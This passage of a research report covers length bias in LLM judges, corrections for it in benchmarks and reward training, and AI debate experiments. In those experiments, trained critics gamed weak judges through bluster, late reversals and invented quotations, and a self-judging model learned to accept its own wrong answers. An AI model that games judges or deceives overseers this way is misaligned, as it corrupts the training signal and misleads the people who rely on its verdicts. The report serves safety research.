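P(chatbot wins) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + ψ × γ).

Here θ is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline, γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ is how differently difficulty affects the two models. Δ is how much longer the chatbot's response is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each further paragraph adds less to the length term. The adjusted win rate is the average of σ(θ + ψ × γ) over all instructions, with the length term set to zero.

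Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the difficulty term is 0. A response one standard deviation longer than the baseline response gains 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 from its length, so its predicted chance of winning is σ(0.21), or 55%. Without the length term, the chance is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by telling chatbots to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

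| Chatbot | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Adjusted win rate, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |

Adjusting for length removed most of the effect for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 still gained about 12 percentage points from the instruction to be detailed. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out useful information.

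Adjusted rankings also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous pairs of responses. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The models that fell the most places were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for longer responses.

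The correction can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues truncated nearly all of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, and the adjusted win rate was 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. Restricting the size of φ lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed only the length it requested from a Llama 3 model and obtained adjusted win rates from 23% to 29%.

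### Building the adjustment into training

These corrections apply to finished responses, but developers can also remove length from the reward before training a chatbot on it. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model to give each response one score for quality and another for length, which together must add up to a score that predicts which response people preferred. An extra term in the training objective pushes the length score to follow the token count and the quality score to be independent of it. *ODIN* then discards the length score and trains the chatbot on the quality score alone.

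An ordinary reward model's ranking of responses had a correlation of 0.42 with their length, compared with 0.01 for the quality score. The quality score was almost as accurate at predicting human preferences, at 69.2% versus 70.1%. Some imbalance remained, since the quality score agreed with people 45% of the time when they had preferred the shorter response, up from 39% for the ordinary model. Training with the quality score gave better results than training with a length penalty at the same average length. Eight student raters also preferred chatbots trained with the quality score to chatbots trained with the penalty whose responses were similar in length.

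Park, Ermon and colleagues adapted the idea to DPO, aiming to maximize the reward minus α times the length. In the DPO formula, this adds α × (preferred length − rejected length) to the gap between the two implicit rewards. If α is 0.01 per token and the preferred text is 100 tokens longer, that text's probability of winning under the formula is already σ(1), or 73%, at the start of training. The pair therefore has only 27% of the maximum influence on the model, instead of the usual 50%. If the preferred text is 100 tokens shorter, the pair has 73% of the maximum influence, so the model learns most from pairs in which the shorter text won.

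A team that trains debaters with DPO, as Arnesen and colleagues did, could use Park and colleagues' formula directly. ODIN is harder to apply because the judge in a debate is usually frozen. Dubois and colleagues note the same obstacle for chatbot benchmarks with closed judges. Their own correction needs only the verdicts and the lengths, so they suggest that developers could use it in RLHF.

### Results under continued optimisation

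A correction that works on existing responses can fail once a model trains against it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8. Raising λ from 0 to 8 cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. With λ at 0, training changed neither trivia accuracy nor confidence. The researchers chose λ by hand instead of fitting it to the reward model's bias, so a smaller value might have done less harm.

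They also tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school-level maths problems, all five tended to score longer responses higher. When they used the corrected scores for best-of-N selection, maths accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one of the reward models.

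The difference between those two correlations matters for debate because training compares critiques of the same solution. A coefficient fitted across many problems could reflect that some problems both need longer critiques and are easier for the critic to win. Developers would need to fit it to critiques of the same solution.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can establish that a correction will succeed, even if the true quality of every response is known. Discouraging length lowers quality if the trained model's longer responses are usually its better ones, and raises quality if they are usually worse. A fixed set of responses written by other models may not show which is true of the trained model. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough about the trained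 model's outputs to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

Li and colleagues got a better result with a method that rescales rewards for length within each group of sampled answers. Their larger model's answers, which had doubled in length under ordinary GRPO, grew by only 7 tokens with rescaling, and the model's benchmark score reached 92.8 instead of 90.6. The judge's bias toward length can't explain a higher score for shorter answers. Answers grew early in training and then shrank, so a developer who stopped the run at its midpoint might have concluded that the method was failing.

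### An adjusted reward for debate

Nobody appears to have published a study that trains debaters on length-adjusted verdicts. Kenton and colleagues, who relied on word limits, call for less restrictive ways to balance the game. The adjustment itself would take one line of code:

reward = σ(ln(p / (1 − p)) − β × d).

Here p is the debater's share of the votes, d is how much longer its text is, in hundreds of words, and β is the fitted strength of the judge's preference for length. The logarithm turns the vote share into log-odds, the scale on which quality and length add in the earlier logistic model of the incentive.

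Suppose β is 0.4 and two debaters with assigned sides write 350 and 150 words. The wordier one wins six of the eight votes, so its log-odds are ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. Its 200 extra words account for 0.4 × 2 = 0.80, which leaves 0.30. Its reward is σ(0.30) = 0.57 instead of 0.75, and its opponent gets 0.43. With five votes instead of six, the wordier debater would get only 0.43 despite winning the majority.

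If the logistic model is right and β is accurate, debaters gain nothing by padding, whatever their win rate. A fixed penalty per word can't achieve this, because padding raises the chance of winning more in an even contest than in a lopsided one. But if the true β is 0.4 and the fitted value is 0.3, a quarter of the incentive to pad remains. If the fitted value is 0.5, debaters gain by leaving out words that do no harm.

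Proposer-critic debates need a different definition of d. Developers could compare each critique's length with a fixed reference, such as 100 words, instead of with the solution's length. The proposer would still receive 1 minus the critic's adjusted reward, so a critic could no longer push the proposer's reward towards 0 through length alone.

Unanimous verdicts are harder to adjust, because a critic that wins all eight votes has infinite log-odds and subtracting 0.8 changes nothing. A common remedy is to add half a vote to each side, which turns eight to nil into 8.5 to 0.5 and gives log-odds of 2.83. A critique 200 words above the reference would then earn 0.88. But one 1,000 words above it would lose 4.0 and earn at most 0.24, however good it was, because 2.83 is the highest log-odds possible with eight votes. In DeepMind's runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate,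 so the adjustment would probably have needed a generous word limit as well.

### Penalising a thorough critic

Extra words can contain real evidence, so adjusting for length might penalize the most thorough critic. In Soumik's truncation pairs, for instance, the complete answer was better and averaged about 290 words longer. With β = 0.4, the adjustment would subtract 1.16 from the complete answer's log-odds. If the judge preferred that answer with 90% probability, its reward would drop to 0.74. At 75%, its reward would drop to 0.48, which would reverse a correct verdict.

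Whether this happens depends on how developers estimate β. On ordinary transcripts, critics that find more errors also tend to write more, so a β estimated by regressing votes on length includes some of the effect of finding errors. Developers could avoid this by fitting β to padded and condensed versions of the same critiques, which make the same claims at different lengths. The subtraction would then remove only the judge's response to length itself, and a critic that used 200 more words to prove its point would keep the votes its proof won.

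The reply is weaker in practice than in theory. Padding written by another model may differ from the extra text a trained critic writes, and the judge may react differently to it. Condensing can also remove explanations that a weak judge needed. To check for this kind of overcorrection, Lamparth and colleagues propose applying several fractions of the adjustment, between 0 and 1, and measuring the true quality of the model that results from each. If some fraction beats no adjustment, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is removing useful information, and a smaller coefficient won't fix it. For debate, a team could run this check on mathematics problems with an answer key, although the best fraction there might not suit essays or research.

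### A coefficient that goes out of date

Even a carefully fitted β describes only how the judge responded to the critiques available when it was fitted. If those critiques are 60 to 140 words long, they provide little evidence about the effect of 600 words. The judge's preference for length might level off, as the tanh function in AlpacaEval assumes, or reverse if the judge starts to penalize repetition. Chen and colleagues similarly found a fixed coefficient hard to derive because the relation between reward and length can keep changing while a model trains.

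A simulation by Lamparth and colleagues illustrates how large the error can be. The reward depended on a feature such as length and on its square. With the same reward function, the best-fitting linear coefficient was +1.0 in one sample and −1.4 in another where the feature's average was 1.5 standard deviations lower. A correction based on the second sample would have rewarded the feature instead of penalizing it.

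The obvious remedy is to refit β during training, much as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* did with its reward. Each refit there weighted the original data and recent outputs equally, so that the reward still penalizes earlier exploits. Preparation before training may not be enough, since *MiniMax-M1* had to recalibrate its reward models during training despite having used varied data and adversarial examples. Refitting β would take much less work than retraining a reward model, because β is one number and fitting it requires no correct answers.

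But refitting on the debaters' own transcripts would let them influence the coefficient, as in the truncation attack on AlpacaEval. If a critic wrote only a few words whenever it was likely to lose, short critiques would lose more often, which would raise the fitted β. The adjusted reward would then give the critic a bonus for brevity in those same debates. Padded and condensed versions of recent critiques would be safer data, because the developers, rather than the critic, would decide which ones were short.

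Developers could also drop β and compare only critiques of nearly equal length. Training already samples several critiques of each solution, so a program could pair those within, say, ten words of each other and reward the better one in each pair. Changes in the judge's preference for length would hardly affect these comparisons. However, training would discard many other comparisons and would never teach the model whether a longer critique was worth its extra words.

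### Debate compared with extra thinking

Adding a critique and a rebuttal also adds computation, which could improve results even if the arguments contributed nothing. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, using best-of-N selection as a cheap substitute for training. They chose 28 questions from three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (formal proofs). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each debate with a single word, and the researchers used the probability of "yes" as the proposer's win rate.

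On LiveCodeBench, picking the judge's favorite solution without any debate raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique prevented this. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI but reduced it on miniF2F-Lean. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy on average.

To control for computation, the researchers had Sonnet write new solutions with a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest combined critique and rebuttal. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks. Debate still did better than this control on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but worse on miniF2F-Lean. With only 28 questions in total, the pattern across benchmarks is tentative.

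This comparison controls for how much computation goes into an answer, but not for the judge's bias toward longer text. The judge doesn't see the proposer's extra thinking, so it reads a much shorter text in the control than in a debate.

In one printed pair of critiques, the shorter one does win. Both attack the same wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching tree. For a tree with two branches of length one, the formula gives 6, but the true average is 5. The longer critique also calculates 6 and accepts that the formula matches, and the proposer's win rate is 0.59. The shorter critique calculates 4, which is also wrong, but it correctly concludes that the formula fails for this tree, and the proposer's win rate falls to 0.

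A single pair can't establish how this judge responds to length. Gould and colleagues have 50 scored critiques of every solution, enough for a first estimate of β among critiques of the same solution, but they have not published one.

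## What debaters do when they cannot win by length

Limiting length or adjusting for it removes one way for critics to win without being right, but they can still find others. In 2026, two teams trained critics with a maximum length for each turn, and both teams' critics began to bluster.

### Harsh critiques and late reversals

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to play both proposer and critic on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in some runs and a frozen copy of the debaters' starting model in others. Each text a debater wrote, private or visible, could have at most 768 tokens, so a critique could run to about 500 words, several times what DeepMind allowed. Critics may still have gained from length, but the researchers report no word counts.

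The researchers tested two-turn debates and four-turn debates, which added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final statement by the critic. For comparison, they trained one proposer on the answer key and another on the judge's verdict with no critic. Each training step used 512 debates, eight for each of 64 problems, and 100 steps cost about $250. The published results come from a single random seed.

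The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the answer key. With the Qwen judge, which could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, the methods gave similar results.

In four-turn debates with the Llama judge, however, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, repetitive language, for instance by insisting that it was incomplete and not a proof. It had also learned to say in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its last. The proposer therefore had nothing to rebut at first and no turn left to answer the later accusation. The same tactics appeared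 with the Qwen judge, but the verdicts worsened more slowly and less severely.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, which reward the critic only for a rejection and give it the last word. The choice of problems may also have contributed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of them before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, a critic that wins only when there is a real error wins 10% of debates, and it has to mislead the judge to win more. On DeepMind's harder problems, where accuracy peaked at about 75%, such a critic could win about 25%. The incentive to bluster therefore grows as the proposer improves, whatever the word limit.

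### Tactics within DeepMind's word limits

DeepMind's critic, limited to 150 words per critique, developed two main strategies against the ordinary judge. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. The critic often conceded that a solution was correct early in training but rarely did so by the end.

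The critic's style was cruder than its strategies. Kenton and colleagues write in their blog post that it used bold type and capitals and demanded a verdict against the proposer, claiming some catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The judge was told to ignore persuasive language, but bold type may have won some votes anyway, since most of the judges Soumik tested strongly preferred formatted text. It can't have won too many undeserved votes, because the judge's reliability stayed fairly stable in these runs.

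DeepMind's deliberately weakened judge was much easier to mislead. Against it, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution. Nearly all of the critic's valid objections were about the proposer's copying errors. When the proposer was given a rebuttal, it too learned to use bold type and capitals, and it made accusations against the critic.

The strength of the judge seems to have affected the critic's tactics more than the word limit did. Both judges read short critiques, but the critic mostly offered one of them skipped steps and quibbles and the other fabrications. Kenton and colleagues don't say how often each tactic appeared, so this comparison is rough. If the word limit had pushed critics from padding into bluster, the tightest limits should have produced the most bluster, but critiques were more aggressive at 150 words than at lower limits. Critics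 without a limit may have blustered just as much, at greater length.

### Convincing errors without extra words

Single-player training gives clearer evidence that judge hacking doesn't depend on length. In each of two rounds, Zhou's Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 maths questions, judged them without an answer key, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. By the end, it accepted 94% of its answers, though only about 20% were right.

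Accuracy was so low because Zhou deliberately had the model answer tersely, without its usual reasoning. A judge can only overrate a model that makes mistakes. If the model's accuracy is a, the judge's pass rate can exceed it by at most 1 − a, when the judge accepts every answer. For another version of the model that was allowed to reason and got 84% of its answers right, the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only about 9 percentage points.

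The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers. A Gemma judge went from 76% to 92%, and a Qwen judge over three times the size of the trained model went from 57% to 77%. When a panel of three judges from different developers had to agree, it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. That share rose from 41% to 73% when Zhou used such a panel as the training reward.

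Zhou set a maximum length for each answer but did not otherwise control for length. The wrong answers that the Qwen judge accepted were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. They got shorter during training, so extra words can't explain why the judge accepted them. DPO's tendency to lengthen text is unlikely to explain why only the Gemma model's outputs got longer, because Zhou used a length-normalised version of DPO for Gemma and the ordinary version for Qwen.

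These experiments had no critic, and Zhou regards debate as a separate mechanism because an opponent can expose an error. An arithmetic mistake in a short solution should be easy to point out in 50 words. But the results of Wells and colleagues suggest that a critic that calls every solution wrong doesn't help the judge identify the wrong ones.

### Whether the critic's conduct matters

Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic can be allowed to lie as long as the proposer ends up correct and well behaved, since developers discard the critiques after training. An aggressive critic also makes the test conservative, because the proposer has to write a solution convincing enough to survive any attack. Arcadia Alignment similarly argues that the proposer can become more accurate even if the judge does not, as long as the judge's verdicts favour correct solutions on average.

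For example, suppose that 80 of 100 solutions are right, and that the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluster, the judge accepts 30% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84% | 0.50 |
| After | 24 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 43% | 0.23 |

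The verdicts are now wrong more often than right, but a right solution still earns 25 percentage points more than a wrong one. Wells and colleagues trained on the difference between each reward and its group's average, so a lower average does no harm by itself. Learning would be slower, because that gap was 50 points before.

The opposing view is that a critic that attacks everything gives the judge no information. An accusation is informative only if it is more common, or more convincing, when the solution is wrong. Unfounded objections can even discredit a true one. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment turned off private reasoning for their critics, which then named several supposed flaws in the text, withdrew them, and only later found a real one. The researchers say a judge becomes very suspicious of the real flaw after reading the false ones, though they didn't measure this.

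One of their printed critiques shows what selection can favour when the critic can't find an input on which a wrong program fails. The critique lists three flaws and offers a "concrete failing case", in which it miscalculates two of four costs and then concedes that the program gets the right result. The judge scored this critique as the strongest. Selecting for the most damaging critiques reduced the proposer's accuracy on this question. It helped on five of the ten programming questions, because the selected critiques were better at working out real counterexamples.

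The training results support each side in part.

| Experiment | Judge's reliability | Proposer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wells and colleagues, four turns, Llama judge | Fell sharply | Kept rising |
| DeepMind, ordinary judge, short critiques | Stayed fairly stable | Held near its peak |
| DeepMind, weakened judge, both debaters told to mislead | Lower than with ordinary prompts | Similar peak |
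| DeepMind, weakened judge, critique and then rebuttal added | Improved with each turn | Improved with each turn |
| DeepMind, no word limit | Not reported | Collapsed |

The third experiment most directly tests a dishonest critic. Kenton and colleagues told the critic that it could lie and should lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the weakened judge often accepted them. Even so, the proposer learned to ignore its own instructions to mislead and reached about its usual peak accuracy. Together with Wells and colleagues' result, this is fair evidence that a proposer can improve despite a dishonest critic and many wrong verdicts.

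The fourth experiment is evidence that reliable verdicts still help. The collapse without a word limit suggests that a dishonest critic can stop being tolerable if it wins so often that correct solutions lose their advantage. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that how fast reliability declines may matter more than its level, although a low level slows learning. A developer without an answer key can't measure the decline or the level directly, so they can't easily tell whether a dishonest critic is harmless or about to ruin the training signal.

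Proposer accuracy also doesn't measure a possible harm. The critic and proposer are the same network, so developers who discard the critic's text still keep the critic. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for getting around its instructions could generalise into a broader willingness to misbehave, and they present debate as a way to prevent this. By the same reasoning, a network rewarded for inventing quotations as the critic might become less honest in other roles. The proposer's later solutions contain no fake endorsements, which is somewhat reassuring, but the team leaves the effects of debate training on deception to future work. Using separate networks would reduce the risk but double the memory needed.

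### Remedies for bluster

Wells and colleagues propose a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, but they have not reported a test of it. Deciding when the proposer has shown this would be difficult, because a proposer would gain by calling every critique spurious and a judge that falls for bluster could hardly tell which ones are. The penalty would be easier to apply to claims that a program can check. Khan and colleagues already used a program to verify quotations from a story, and a similar one could compare the critic's quotations with the proposer's solution. It would catch invented quotations without an answer key, but not a false claim that a proof is incomplete.

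DeepMind tried two other ways to discourage the critic from attacking correct solutions. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws, but the results were no better than without a critic. They also experimented with rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. This removed the incentive to lie, but it required an answer key, and debate is supposed to work without one.

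Another option is to prompt the critic without training it, so that it never learns which bluffs work. Untrained critics helped in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments but not in DeepMind's preliminary training runs. Selecting among ten or twenty samples optimizes against the judge much less than a full training run does, so a prompted critic may be enough only while the proposer has had little chance to learn how to defeat it.

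Simultaneous final statements, also proposed by Wells and colleagues, would stop the critic from tailoring its last attack to the proposer's last defence. A late reversal would still be possible, because the proposer couldn't answer an accusation made in the critic's final statement. To prevent this, the judge would have to disregard new accusations at that stage. Nobody has published a test of simultaneous final statements in proposer-critic training. Anthropic's debater in 2023 wrote without seeing the opposing argument and still learned a stock phrase that misled the judge. DeepMind's rebuttal let the proposer speak last instead, which helped the weakened judge but led the proposer to bluster as well.

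Stronger judges have had the most testing. The Qwen judge slowed the decline that Wells and colleagues saw with Llama, and DeepMind's ordinary judge performed better than the weakened one. Neither result suggests that a somewhat better judge would solve the problem, and Zhou's larger judges still accepted most of the wrong answers. Letting a judge reason before deciding can also make little difference. When Arcadia Alignment tried this, accuracy rose noticeably only in the version without a critic.

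Developers can also train the judge. Anthropic trained its judge alongside the debater to get rid of the stock phrase. Arnesen and colleagues trained theirs before the debaters, so that its stated confidence would match how often it was right. They did this because the judge in an earlier study had believed a lone arguer about 90% of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Either kind of training requires correct answers or human verdicts, and a judge trained only in advance can't adapt to tactics that debaters discover later.

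The largest improvement came from making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, and accept only a match. Under this rule, Zhou's judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 72% when it was told to recompute the solution and reject it if uncertain. The judge could see the proposed answer in both cases. In a related version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer, and training on those verdicts produced no judge hacking.

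Having the judge solve the problem first works only if the judge can solve it. On programming tasks, writing its own solution first made the smallest judge slightly easier to fool, while it helped judges several times larger. DeepMind's judge solves about two thirds of its problems. If it had to reject every solution that didn't match its own answer, it would reject correct solutions whenever its own answer was wrong, and the critique would have no influence on the verdict. A looser rule could let the judge answer first, read the debate and then change its answer for a stated reason, but nobody has published a training run that tests whether a blustering critic could persuade it to abandon a correct answer.
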